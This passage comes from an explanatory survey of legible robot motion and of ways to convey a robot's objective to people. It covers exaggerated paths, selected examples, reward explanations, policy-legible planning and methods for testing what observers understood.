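She would make a similar mistake, more slowly, if she never ruled anything out, and each legible trip she saw would make her more wrong about the robot's objective. Suppose she starts out 80% sure that the aisle costs nothing, splits the other 20% evenly among the remaining values, and assumes that a trip's probability falls exponentially with the number of wasted steps. After one wide swing, she gives 39% to the aisle costing nothing and 54% to a cost of 3 or more. After a second such swing, the figures are 9% and 88%.

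People treat a robot's turns as evidence of its preferences. Li, Scalise and colleagues (2017) generated robot paths with deliberately placed changes of direction and tested what observers learned from them. The turns helped observers work out which kinds of terrain the robot preferred and predict its paths through new environments more accurately. The robot really had the preferences that observers inferred, so the experiment doesn't measure how far a turn made only to signal a goal would mislead them.

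### Legible motion in ordinary rooms

A robot with a legible planner can still reveal something about its objective. In a room with one plausible goal, the observer is certain of the goal from the start, so the legibility score can't rise and the planner keeps the path with the lowest C. If the designer built C from the robot's own weights, that path is the one an efficient robot would take. A person who sees the robot in many such rooms gets the same kind of evidence as someone who watches selected examples, although nobody chose the rooms to be informative.

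Even in rooms with two goals, a limit on exaggeration can give an observer some information. Suppose the right-hand aisle has a rug tile that the robot can't avoid, so swinging wide adds a penalty of 2 + w points, and the robot accepts a penalty of at most 4 points for exaggeration. It would swing wide if w were 0 or 1. The true w is 3, which makes the penalty 5, so the robot takes the middle aisle. An observer who knows the limit can therefore rule out 0 and 1.

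But she has to know the size of the allowance. A robot with an allowance of only 1 point would stay in the middle aisle whatever weight it gave to rugs. If she knows neither w nor the allowance, she can't separate their effects by watching a single trip. Few people who work near a robot will have heard of a trust region.

### When the observer recognises the signal

Perhaps people would realise the robot is swinging wide for their benefit. When someone holds a cup at an odd angle so a friend can take the handle, the friend doesn't assume the holder dislikes the normal grip.

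If the newcomer knows that the robot always swings wide when there are two cups, the trip is equally likely whatever the middle aisle costs, so her belief that the aisle costs nothing stays at 80%. Recognising the signal protects her from the mistake, but she learns nothing about the aisle from the trip. If she thinks there is only a one in four chance that the robot always does this, and otherwise judges the trip by its wasted steps as before, her belief falls to 61%.

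There is little evidence about how often people recognise exaggerated motion as a message about the goal. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study with the dot, the largest trust region made people believe more strongly that the dot was going to neither goal, so they can't all have understood the exaggeration this way.

A designer can make the signal easier to recognise by showing the robot fetching the only cup in the room, then repeating the trip with a second cup present. The robot takes the middle aisle the first time and swings wide the second time. Only the number of cups has changed, so the robot can't be swinging wide just to avoid the aisle. But it is probably simpler to tell people that the robot swings wide to show which object it is going to.

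A robot might also exaggerate its motion to convey its objective, which would combine the two methods. Its planner would have to model an observer who is uncertain about the objective's weights, which the standard legible planner doesn't do.

### Features the observer doesn't have in mind

Selected examples depend on the observer already knowing which features matter. Huang and colleagues leave the problem of reaching agreement on those features to future work.

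Suppose the rug tile is in sunlight in both informative rooms, and the observer thinks the robot avoids sunlight to protect its camera. She sees the robot go two steps out of its way to avoid the tile in one room and cross it in the other. She concludes that the robot loses between 2 and 4 points for crossing a sunlit tile, which fits everything she has seen. She is then surprised when the robot goes around a rug in the shade.

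A room with a rug in the shade would have prevented this, but the program's calculation gave no reason to choose one. Its candidates differed only in the value of w, and the two rooms had already eliminated all the wrong values, so it calculated that the observer was 100% certain of the truth. A longer list of rug weights wouldn't help, because none of them accounts for sunlight.

Merker and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a robot learning from a person. If the person's demonstrations pass a laptop at varying distances, the robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just didn't attend to it. The paper gives each feature its own measure of how carefully the person optimises it. When that measure is close to zero, every possible weight on the feature gives the demonstrations the same probability, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't settle the question.

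Their remedy starts by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. A feature people are controlling should stay nearly constant, and one they aren't controlling should vary widely. The threshold for wide variation depends on the feature, so the method simulates robots whose objectives do and don't include it and compares the results with the demonstrations. The robot asks about the features that vary widely.

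A designer choosing examples can make a similar check by listing the features a passenger or co-worker might think of, including ones the robot ignores, and looking for any that always change together in the chosen scenes. This would have caught rugs and sunlight immediately. The designer can then add a scene that separates them, or just tell people that the robot avoids rugs.

### Telling people the reward function

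A designer who has already named the features could also state the weights. "This robot will take two extra steps to avoid a rug tile, but not four" gives the observer as much information as the two rooms did, and it takes a few seconds.

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues for explaining a robot's reward function to a person while the robot is learning what she wants. If she can see where the reward function is still wrong, she can correct it faster.

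A designer could instead show people the robot's best and worst possible trajectories in a scene, but these differ from selected examples. In the rug room with the 2-step detour, the best trajectory goes around the rug, which leaves 3, 5 and 8 as possible values of w. The worst trajectory of a given length stays on the rug tile for as long as it can. This is true for any w above zero, so people learn that the robot dislikes rugs but not how much. Neither trajectory includes the room where the robot crosses a rug, and people need that example to rule out 5 and 8.

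*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports experiments comparing a broad range of explanations of reward functions with different numbers of features. People had a higher workload and understood less as the number of features increased. Direct information about the reward function was effective at every level of complexity, but giving people all or nearly all of it was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which group related features, supported understanding better than anything except direct information. For the more complex reward functions, abstractions were also associated with a lower workload, and people rated them more favourably.

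Sanneman's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, describes experiments that also varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many robots did the work. The results suggest that giving people complete, direct information about the reward function increases their workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if the designer chose ones that suited the domain and the user.

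Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, looked for a way to generate abstractions automatically. They used the information bottleneck, a method that looks for the grouping Z that maximises

$$I(Y;Z) - k\,I(X;Z)$$

Here X is the full set of features, Y is the reward, and Z is the set of groups. I(Y;Z) is the number of bits the groups preserve about the reward, and I(X;Z) is the number they preserve about the features, which measures complexity. The designer sets k, and a larger k makes the method merge more features with similar rewards.

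For an invented example, suppose a robot meets five equally common kinds of floor. Bare boards cost nothing extra, carpet costs 2.8, rugs cost 3, mats cost 3.2 and wet tiles cost 8. The designer could describe them in three ways:

| Description | Complexity | Average error in the cost |
|---|---|---|
| All five kinds separately | 2.32 bits | 0 |
| Boards free, soft coverings about 3, wet tiles 8 | 1.37 bits | 0.08 |
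| Boards free, everything else about 4.25 | 0.72 bits | 1.5 |

The three-part description is much simpler than the full list and almost as accurate. The two-part description is even simpler, but it would badly mislead someone about wet tiles.

Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities match what people experience. Participants saw abstract explanations of reward functions in two settings, one where an agent navigated a grid and another where it collected coloured samples. They rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. In both settings, participants reported a higher workload when explanations were more complex, and they understood the reward function's features less well when explanations had more error.

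People's ability to judge what the agent would do was also related to the error in the grid setting, but not in the colour setting. A person can know roughly what the robot values without being able to predict what it will do. Sanneman and colleagues note that the colour setting needed more complicated pictures to present the abstractions, and warn designers to display abstractions carefully.

These findings suggest trying a direct statement first when there are only a few features and they have ordinary names. They are weaker evidence for using one with a robot like Huang's simulated car, whose five reward weights include ones on how sharply it changes speed and how far it departs from its starting speed. A passenger could read all five weights and still not know whether the car would cut in. An example in which it does cut in shows her how the weights affect its driving, and knowing the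 features makes her less likely to attribute the behavior to the wrong one.

### Choosing a method

The workload findings matter most for people who are already busy. Sanneman and colleagues point out that someone given too much information may take in only part of it, or none, and that designers have to allow for whatever else the person is doing. A trainee with half an hour can study a table of weights or watch eight scenes. A worker reaching for a cup next to a moving arm can't do either, though she can notice which way the arm is going.

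An observer who needs to know both the robot's objective and its goal should learn the objective first. The training can use scenes with a single goal, where the robot has no reason to exaggerate its motion. Training also reduces the legible planner's main weakness, which is that designers don't know what cost function C the observer expects the robot to minimize. After training, her C should be closer to the robot's own cost, so the planner can use that cost with more confidence. People learn imperfectly from examples, so the designer still has to check what she learned. Before she starts work, somebody should tell her that the robot will sometimes swing wide to show where it is going.

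Some robots don't suit either method. Huang notes that examples can convey an objective only if the robot perfectly optimises one, since otherwise its trade-offs won't be consistent across scenes. For a policy that nobody can inspect, she proposes showing people its critical states, the few situations in which its choice of action matters a great deal. In a highly structured place such as a factory, it may be possible to show people everything the robot will do.

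| What the person must learn | Time available | Control over scenes | Person's situation | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object the robot is going to | Seconds | None | Working alongside | Legible motion with a small allowance |
| Which object, where bending the path doesn't help | Seconds | None | Working alongside | A light or spoken announcement |
| Trade-offs among a few features with ordinary names | Minutes | Not needed | Training beforehand | A direct statement, grouping similar features |
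| Trade-offs among features that are hard to picture | Minutes | Full, usually in simulation | Training beforehand | Names of the features, then selected examples that cover every strategy |
| Trade-offs, with no chance to train | Hours or days | None | Working alongside | Efficient motion without exaggeration, plus the names of the features |
| Trade-offs and the current goal | Minutes, then seconds | Full, then none | Training, then working alongside | Selected examples with one goal each, then legible motion after a warning about the swings |
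| What a robot with no consistent objective will do | Minutes | Full | Training beforehand | Critical states |
| Everything the robot does in a fixed workplace | As long as the list takes | Full, with few scenes | Training beforehand | A complete list of situations and responses |

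## Exaggerating to reveal more than a goal

A legible planner bends a robot's path so that people can tell its real goal from the other goals on a list. If the list contains reward functions instead, the same kind of exaggeration can show which one the robot is optimizing.

Suppose a robot is carrying a parcel to the far end of a building, and the observer knows where it is going. The robot loses 1 point per step. The observer thinks it loses either 3 more points or none for stepping on a rug tile, and the truth is none. The main corridor has a bare floor and takes 6 steps. A side corridor takes 7 steps, and the robot has to cross a rug tile that fills its whole width. An efficient robot takes the main corridor under either objective, so the observer learns nothing by watching it. If the robot takes the side corridor, it takes one extra step to show her that there is no penalty for rugs.

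### Rewarding distinctive actions

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, turned this kind of choice into a planning problem called a policy-legible Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the robot picks an action in each state, the action leads to a new state (possibly by chance), and the robot collects a reward. The policy-legible version replaces that reward with the probability that an observer would give to the robot's true reward function after seeing the action:

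$$r_{\text{leg}}(x,a) = P(r_n \mid x, a)$$

Here x is the state, a is the action, and $r_n$ is the true reward function, one of N that the designer has listed. If the observer starts with no preference among them, the probability can take the form that Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give for it:

$$P(r_n \mid x,a) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\, Q_n(x,a))}{\sum_m \exp(\kappa\, Q_m(x,a))}$$

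$Q_n(x,a)$ is the total reward the robot can still expect under $r_n$ if it takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. κ (the Greek letter kappa) sets how much a difference in reward matters to the observer. With κ at 1, the choice of corridor looks like this:

| Robot's choice | Total if it doesn't mind rugs | Total if a rug tile costs 3 | Legible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | −6 | −6 | 0.50 |
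| Side corridor | −7 | −10 | 0.95 |

Entering the side corridor earns more legible reward, although it is the worse route under both objectives. The planner sums the legible reward over all future steps, giving later steps less weight. It may therefore choose an ambiguous action now if that leads to clearer ones soon.

The modelled observer judges each action without considering earlier ones. This keeps the problem almost as easy to solve as an ordinary planning problem, even when actions have uncertain outcomes. A real observer accumulates evidence, so two separate actions that each point to the right objective with 70% probability would together make her 84% confident in it. The planner still scores each action at 0.7.

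The score is also unaffected by waste that lowers the total reward equally under every listed objective. If the side corridor took 17 steps instead of 7, both totals would fall by 10 and the score would still be 0.95. A legible planner that considers only two goals takes ever wider paths for a similar reason. A designer would want to limit how much reward the robot may give up.

In simulation, the method found solutions faster than earlier approaches that could also handle uncertain outcomes, and the solutions were about as legible. Faria and colleagues also ran a user study in which people watched a mobile robot follow a legible policy and tried to infer its goal. The formula applies to any reward function, but the study only asked people to infer goals, so it can't show whether they could infer a trade-off, such as comfort against speed, from a legible policy.

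### Legible teammates

A robot's detour can save effort overall when it shows a partner the robot's goal sooner. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a leader and a follower have to meet at one of several exits, and only the leader knows which. When the leader takes the shortest route, two exits look equally likely for the first five steps, so the follower trails behind and the pair need eighteen moves. A longer but clearer route lets the follower take a short cut, and the pair need only sixteen moves.

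In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) tested this in simulated teams. They first trained all the agents to do the task well together, then froze the follower's behaviour and trained a second version of the leader to maximise the legible reward. The follower used Bayes' rule to infer the leader's next target.

In one task, the pair had to collect six food items from a grid, and both had to be present to pick one up. Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five of seven grid sizes, with about 250 runs on each size. On the other two, the teams were about equal, at 38 steps against 39 and 54 against 55. The follower identified the next item half a step to one step sooner on the smaller grids and 8 to 17 steps sooner on the larger ones. Faria and colleagues call the improvement significant at every size, but they report p = 0.08 on the smallest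 grid.

In the second task, teams hunted seven prey that ran away. On the smallest grid, teams with a legible leader needed about 90 steps, compared with 113 for other teams. On the two larger grids there was no significant difference. Faria and colleagues suspect that the time a leader spends signalling lets the prey bunch together, and they propose a leader that switches to efficient behaviour when this starts.

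All the observers in these tests were programs that used Bayes' rule, much as the leader's planner assumed. A human teammate may be slower to notice a signal or may interpret it differently.

### Regions instead of destinations

Some robots never arrive anywhere. A robot that sweeps a hall or patrols a building has places it prefers to be and no final position, so a planner that measures the distance to each goal has nothing to measure. Persiani and Hellström (2021), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, compute legibility from whole policies instead. The robot starts with a set of trained policies, one of which it is following, and adjusts the value of each action:

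$$Q_{\text{leg}}(\pi_R, s, a) = Q_R(\pi_R, s, a) + \alpha \log P(\pi_R \mid s, a)$$

$Q_R$ is the ordinary value of action a in state s under the robot's true policy $\pi_R$. The logarithm is zero if the action makes the observer certain of that policy and becomes more negative as she grows less sure. The parameter α sets how much reward the robot will give up to make its policy clear.

In the corridor example, suppose the observer expects the robot to be exponentially less likely to take a route the more points it loses there. After the robot enters the side corridor, she gives the true policy a probability of 94%. After it enters the main one, she gives it 43%, because a robot that dislikes rugs would be even more likely to go that way. The robot loses one extra point in the side corridor, which it accepts if α is above about 1.3. If the side corridor took 17 steps, α would have to be above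 17. Keeping the ordinary value in the sum limits how far the robot will go, and the legible reward alone doesn't.

Persiani and Hellström tested the method in a simulated tunnel with patches of four colours. The robot earned points on one colour, got nothing from the others and lost points for hitting an obstacle. They averaged the results over 200 runs:

| α | Share of possible reward, own colour | Share of possible reward, other colours | Runs without a collision | Probability given to the true policy |
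|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

The robot learned to stay off the other colours even though there was no penalty for walking on them. Persiani and Hellström conclude that the losses are noticeable only when α is high. The share of reward supports this, but even at an α of 0.1, collisions rose from 1% to 5% of runs, which would matter a great deal for a physical robot. The observer was a copy of the robot's own network, and no people took part.

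### A short list of objectives

Both methods separate the true reward function from a few alternatives that the designer has written down. Neither recovers continuous weights. In the corridor example, taking the side corridor makes the observer 95% confident in the true reward function because the only alternative she considers is a penalty of 3 points. If she also considered a penalty of half a point, the same action would make her only 60% confident, with 37% on the half-point penalty.

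A finer list makes this worse, because neighbouring values predict almost the same behaviour. These methods therefore suit questions with a few distinct answers, such as which of four floor types a robot is cleaning. A passenger can't use them to learn how many seconds a car will give up for an extra metre of space.

### How people show a task

People exaggerate too when they want somebody to learn from watching them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model this with two steps of inference. An observer who thinks she is watching somebody simply do a task works out a posterior over reward functions. The teacher then picks a trajectory according to how much it would raise that posterior for the true one:

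$$P_{\text{showing}}(\xi \mid \theta) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(\theta \mid \xi)^{s}$$

The exponent s sets how strongly the teacher prefers informative trajectories. When s is zero she picks at random, and as s grows she becomes nearly certain to pick the most informative one available.

In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, people moved through a grid with three possible reward locations. The researchers told one group to reach the reward and promised a bonus for each one they reached. They told the other group to show a partner where the reward was, and the bonus depended on how well the partner then did. The experiment produced usable data from 59 people.

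When the reward was in the upper right and another possible location was in the lower right, moving right first was consistent with either location, while moving up first indicated the correct one. People who were showing took the clearer path an average of 1.82 times out of three such chances per goal, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task (p < .001). They did this even though their partner would have learned the location anyway when the path ended at the reward. People who were showing also swerved more on the way to the lower-right location, which the model hadn't predicted.

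In the second experiment, the relevant feature was tile colour. Orange, purple and cyan could each be safe for people to walk on or lose them 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. People who were showing visited a wider variety of safe colours, and kept to coloured tiles when they could have walked on white ones, which everybody knew were safe. They also went back over tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were only doing the task. Walking back and forth between two safe colours wastes steps for somebody doing the task, but it shows that both colours are safe.

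Ho and colleagues then gave both kinds of trajectory to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the person is just doing the task. Its estimates were closer to the true weights when the trajectories came from people who had been showing. The algorithm estimated continuous weights, unlike the two planners that work from a short list, so showing can help with continuous weights as well.

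Participants in this experiment could make their demonstrations clearer without losing points, because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. The two groups won about the same amount (p = 0.80). We therefore can't tell from these results how much reward people would give up to make a lesson clearer.

### When the best lesson is a worse performance

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a human teaching a robot through lessons that sacrifice some reward. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only she knows it, so the robot has to infer it from what she does.

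In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples infers a preference for staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better overall by making one of each, which loses 0.02 in the demonstration but gains 4.1 afterwards.

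By the same reasoning, she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range, she should make two of whichever she prefers, because the robot's guess will be right and the larger batch is worth more.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared instructive demonstrations with ordinary expert ones in a simulated grid with a simulated human teacher. The robot behaved better after the instructive demonstrations, even though it interpreted both kinds as ordinary expert behaviour.

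The argument also applies when a robot teaches people. A self-driving car could show a slightly worse manoeuvre in a training clip if that helps the passenger predict the car's behaviour on the road. But unlike the robot in the game, the passenger has not agreed to any rules for interpreting the demonstration.

### Showing why a robot is stuck

A robot that can't finish a task needs to communicate what it was trying to do and what stopped it. If its hand closes on a cup and then nothing happens, an observer can't tell whether the cup is too heavy or the robot has paused.

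In *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018), Kwon, Huang and Dragan designed motion for failures with a physical cause, such as an object too heavy to lift or a locked door. As Huang describes the procedure in her dissertation, the robot carries out the task up to the point of failure, then makes an attempt motion that resembles a successful execution as closely as the physical limit allows. If a cup is too heavy to lift, for example, the arm strains upward while the cup holds the hand in place. The robot does all of this three times.

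The planner minimises the distance between the attempt and a successful trajectory, within the robot's physical limits. Kwon and colleagues tried several definitions of distance and chose one based on imitating the movement that the hand would have made. Huang's general formula covers this case in principle, with θ* standing for both the robot's objective and its movement limits, but the method doesn't compute what the observer believes. It relies on the heuristic that an attempt resembling success will reveal both the aim and the obstacle.

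Kwon and colleagues compared these motions with a robot that simply repeated its failed action. People who saw the expressive motions better understood what the robot was trying to do and why it couldn't do it. They also thought better of the robot and were more willing to work with it again. Both robots repeated their attempts, so the shape of the motion probably made the difference. The method doesn't cover failures without a physical obstacle, such as when a robot misidentifies the cup.

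### Recognising a demonstration

Exaggeration works best if the observer knows, or at least senses, that the robot is exaggerating to inform her. Otherwise she may explain the odd behaviour in a way the designer never considered. For example, she might think a robot that swings wide toward a cup prefers to avoid the middle aisle.

Suppose she also considers that the robot might like rugs and earn 2 points for each rug tile it crosses. Such a robot would lose only 5 points in the side corridor, compared with 6 in the main one. If the robot takes the side corridor to show that it doesn't mind rugs, she will think there is a 72% chance that it likes them, a 26% chance that it doesn't mind them and a 2% chance that it dislikes them.

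If somebody has told her that the robot sometimes takes odd routes to show which floors it can tolerate, the detour is no longer evidence of fondness. The other two explanations remain, and she assigns a 94% probability to the true one.

This condition may still hold even though the standard algorithm learned better from showing without treating the demonstrations as lessons. Ho and colleagues had restricted the algorithm so that only the goal tile could have a positive weight, so it couldn't infer that a person enjoyed the orange tiles, however often she walked back and forth over them. People watching a robot don't have this restriction unless someone tells them about it.

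Some evidence suggests that people learn more when they know they are being taught. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which children imitated an adult's actions more often, and formed more abstract ideas of what an object does, when the adult signalled that she was teaching. The extra steps may themselves signal teaching, since someone who only wanted to reach the reward would have little reason to walk over the same two tiles three times.

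The attempt motions could go wrong in a different way. An observer who believes the straining is real may think that the robot hasn't noticed the door is locked, or that it will break the handle unless she steps in. Repetition makes the message easier to notice but could also make the robot seem stubborn.

Speech avoids most of this, because people are unlikely to mistake a spoken statement of the plan for a sign of what the robot prefers. In *The Mirror Agent Model*, a later overview of their work, Persiani and Hellström describe a robot that announces parts of its plan, starting with the actions that would tell the listener the most. In a user study, people guessed its goal much sooner than when it listed the actions in order or in reverse. On average, the most useful actions to mention were those that directly achieved the goal.

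### Choosing the scene as well as the motion

Selected examples can often teach the same thing as an exaggerated motion without the risk. Suppose the designer of the parcel robot shows two scenes. In the first, a rug tile lies on the direct path, and going around it would take one extra step. The robot crosses it, so the penalty for a rug tile is less than 1 point. In the second, the robot takes the main corridor instead of the side corridor with the rug, so the reward for a rug tile is at most 1 point. An observer who takes both scenes at face value learns that the robot is roughly indifferent to rugs.

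Exaggeration could help when the scenes alone don't produce visible differences. Suppose a car leaves 1.3 metres when it passes a cyclist, and the passenger can't distinguish passes that differ by 30 centimetres or less. After watching a normal pass, she would accept any objective that leaves between 1 and 1.6 metres. If the car exaggerates and leaves 1.5 metres, she would accept any that leaves between 1.2 and 1.8. She can now rule out a car that leaves 1.1 metres, but she can no longer rule out one that leaves 1.7.

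In this case, exaggeration shifts the range of objectives she accepts without narrowing it. This helps when the only plausible alternatives lie on one side, such as when the designer just wants to show that the car isn't aggressive. But too much exaggeration, such as leaving 1.7 metres, would make her rule out the car's true objective along with the wrong ones, which can't happen with optimal examples.

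The direction of the exaggeration also matters for safety. A passenger who takes the clip literally will expect more room than the car normally leaves. Exaggerated clips should be labeled as such, and ideally shown beside the normal pass.

A program that combined the two methods would search over scenes and trajectories together:

$$\max_{E_i,\,\xi_i} P(\theta^* \mid \xi_{1:n}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_{\theta^*}(\xi_i^*) - R_{\theta^*}(\xi_i) \le \epsilon$$

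$E_i$ is the scene for example i, $\xi_i$ is the trajectory shown in it, and $\xi_i^*$ is the optimal trajectory there. The robot may sacrifice at most ε reward in one example. If ε is zero, the robot can only choose scenes in which to show optimal behaviour, and if the scene is fixed, it can only exaggerate its motion.

Searching 100 exaggerated trajectories for each scene in Huang's driving simulator would take roughly 2 billion comparisons, because the program would compare about 2 million trajectories with each of the 1,000 candidate objectives. Each comparison would take much less computation than planning a new trajectory, and the program could first discard the scenes in which the other car doesn't matter.

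Faria and colleagues came closest to testing the combination in *Guess what I'm doing*. They showed a simulated learner either the legible action or the optimal action in randomly chosen states. The learner inferred the reward function better from the legible actions. Because the states were random, the experiment tested exaggeration across many situations but not the choice of situations. It also did not test human learners.

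None of these researchers tested exaggerated examples in well-chosen scenes on people. Huang's participants saw chosen scenes with optimal driving, and Ho and colleagues' participants did the exaggerating themselves, in grids they hadn't chosen. We therefore don't know whether people would learn more from such examples than from optimal ones, or would mostly learn that the robot behaves strangely.

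## Testing what people have understood

A legible path or a set of selected examples works only if people draw the conclusion that the designer's model predicts, so the designer has to test whether they do. Legible motion and selected examples need separate tests, because a person can recognise the robot's goal without understanding its objective, or vice versa.

### Testing whether people recognise a goal

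In the simplest test, a person watches a video and stops it as soon as she thinks she knows the goal, and an earlier correct guess scores more. Dragan and Srinivasa used this test with the dot and HERB.

A single score for speed and accuracy can be the same for viewers who understood the motion very differently. Suppose the video lasts 20 seconds, there are two cups, and a correct guess scores the number of seconds left. A person who waits until halfway and is always right scores 10. A person who stops the video immediately and guesses blindly also averages 10, because half of her guesses score 20 and the rest score nothing. The average is 10 again if half the viewers recognise the goal after 2 seconds and the other half only after 18. The experimenter should therefore report the share of correct guesses and the spread of stopping times as well as the average score.

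This test also can't measure what people believe at moments when nobody stops the video, as Dragan and Srinivasa found with the dot.

To test understanding at a fixed moment, the experimenter stops the video when a real observer would have to act, then asks the viewer to name the robot's goal and rate her confidence. A confident wrong answer counts against the path. With two possible goals, a viewer who guesses blindly will be right about half the time, so the ratings help separate recognition from luck. This test doesn't measure how well viewers understand the motion at other moments.

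Tracking people's beliefs over time requires cutting the motion off at several points. In a study of deliberately misleading motion, Dragan used six evenly spaced cuts and showed each person only one clip, which required 360 people to compare three paths. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, showed each person the first 25% of a motion, then 50%, 75% and all of it. This needs a quarter as many people as showing each person one clip, but people may be slow to give up an earlier guess.

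People should always be able to answer "neither", because a viewer who has to pick a goal may name the right one while doubting that the robot is going to either, as happened with the dot's most exaggerated path. It also helps to offer "can't tell yet" as a separate answer, because a person who can't tell will probably wait, but a person who is sure the robot is heading somewhere else may step into its way.

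The experimenter should also ask people why they gave their answer. In a game where a robot arm feinted toward one bottle and took the other, five of Dragan's twelve players thought the feint was unintentional. Three of those five put it down to the way they thought the arm worked, for example that it had to stretch out first. An observer who explains a legible bend in its path the same way may learn nothing about the goal from it.

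### Testing whether people understand an objective

A robot's objective determines what it does in every scene, so a test of whether people understand the objective has to use scenes they haven't watched. In each scene, a designer can ask people which of several paths the robot would take, as Huang and colleagues did in the driving study. The designer has to choose the scenes and the wrong paths carefully.

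The robot that loses 1 point for each step and 3 for each rug tile goes around a rug tile if the detour adds 2 steps and crosses it if the detour adds 4. A person who has learned only that the robot avoids rugs would get a perfect score if every test room had a short detour, but 50% if the robot crossed the rug in half of the rooms. The test therefore needs scenes where the robot does the opposite of what it did in the examples she is most likely to remember.

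Some scenes should also separate people who inferred the trade-off from people who remember examples. Suppose somebody has watched the robot in the rooms with detours of 2 and 4 steps, and a new room has three rug tiles in a row and a detour of 5 steps. If she remembers only that the robot crosses when the detour is long, she will expect it to cross. If she has worked out that the robot loses between 2 and 4 points for each rug tile, she will expect it to go around, because it would lose at least 6 points by crossing.

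In a multiple-choice test, the wrong options should be the paths that a robot with a plausible wrong objective would take. If the wrong options are absurd, people can eliminate them without having learned anything. The experimenter also needs a group that has seen no examples, because people may guess much of the behaviour from common sense.

A person can predict the robot's path correctly for the wrong reason. If every rug in the test lies in sunlight, a person who thinks the robot avoids sunlight gets every answer right, so the test needs rugs in the shade and sunlit tiles without rugs. Counting correct answers also gives a near miss the same score as a serious mistake. Lee and colleagues measured regret, which is larger for more serious mistakes. Wrongly predicting that the robot will cross one rug tile instead of taking a 2-step detour gives a regret of 1 point, and wrongly predicting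 that it will cross three tiles instead of taking a 5-step detour gives 4.

Asking people to state the weights can't replace this test, because in the reward-explanation study by Sanneman and colleagues, knowing the reward function's features and predicting the agent's behaviour did not always go together.

### Why a high score from the planner's own model proves little

A legible planner searches for the path that its observer model scores highest. If the designer then uses the same model to compare that path with the straight one, the legible path wins because it was chosen for its score. This result shows that the optimisation worked, but not that people understand the robot's motion better.

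The search also favours paths whose legibility the model overestimates. Suppose people would recognise the goal 70% of the time on each of 100 paths, and the model's estimates scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest estimate would be about 95%, but people watching that path would still recognise the goal only 70% of the time.

Papers that propose a legibility formula usually compare one path from their own planner with one from a baseline. Comparing ten formulas this way would take 45 experiments, each testing a formula on a single reach. Wallkotter and colleagues instead collected people's guesses once, about a fixed set of paths that no planner had optimised, and then checked how well each formula's scores matched the guesses.

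In one study, researchers designed eight motions by hand for a real arm reaching for one of three coloured objects, and cut each at four points to make 32 clips. They recruited 640 people, about 80 for each motion, and measured how legible each clip was by the share of people who named the right object. They then scored the clips with ten formulas from six papers and compared each formula's ranking with people's. A rank correlation of 1 means that a formula puts the clips in the same order as people do, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

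Most correlations were around 0.5. Busch and colleagues' score had the strongest correlation, but it is calculated from people's guesses, so it can't replace a user study. Wallkotter and colleagues recommend a formula by Bodden and colleagues that measures how directly the hand is moving toward the goal.

All the formulas designed as rewards for reinforcement learning had negative correlations. They subtract points for path length, and a clip that shows more of the motion has a longer path but is also easier to interpret. Clip length may also inflate the correlations for some of the other formulas. If a formula's score rises as the hand gets closer to the object, it will match people's guesses to some extent even if it doesn't distinguish clear reaches from unclear ones. Because Wallkotter and colleagues pooled clips of all four lengths, the correlation of 0.5 doesn't show how well the formulas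 compare different paths at the same moment.

The formulas also don't fully agree with one another. Most pairs had a correlation above 0.5, but Dragan and Srinivasa's formula had only a low or medium correlation with the others, although it matched people's guesses about as well as they did. Two formulas can each have a correlation of 0.5 with people's answers and no correlation with each other. Wallkotter and colleagues think Dragan and Srinivasa's formula differs from the others because many of them were attempts to improve on it. They ignored the sign of the correlations when they compared formulas, so two formulas that ranked the clips in opposite orders would count as agreeing.

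A second experiment tested the viewing angle. Each of 102 people watched the first half of two simulated reaches from one of three angles. The angle changed how often people guessed correctly, but only Nikolaidis and colleagues' viewpoint formula and Busch and colleagues' score take it into account. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula gave the straight reach the higher legibility score, whereas people guessed correctly more often for the other reach. This is a single wrong comparison, since the experiment used only two reaches, but a mistake like this would lead a planner to choose the less legible path.

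Wallkotter and colleagues used each formula with its published settings, so tuning might have improved the results. A designer can reuse their method by collecting people's guesses on a varied set of paths and testing any number of formulas against them without recruiting more people. The set should include heavily exaggerated paths, since a planner is likely to produce them.

### Working beside a legible robot

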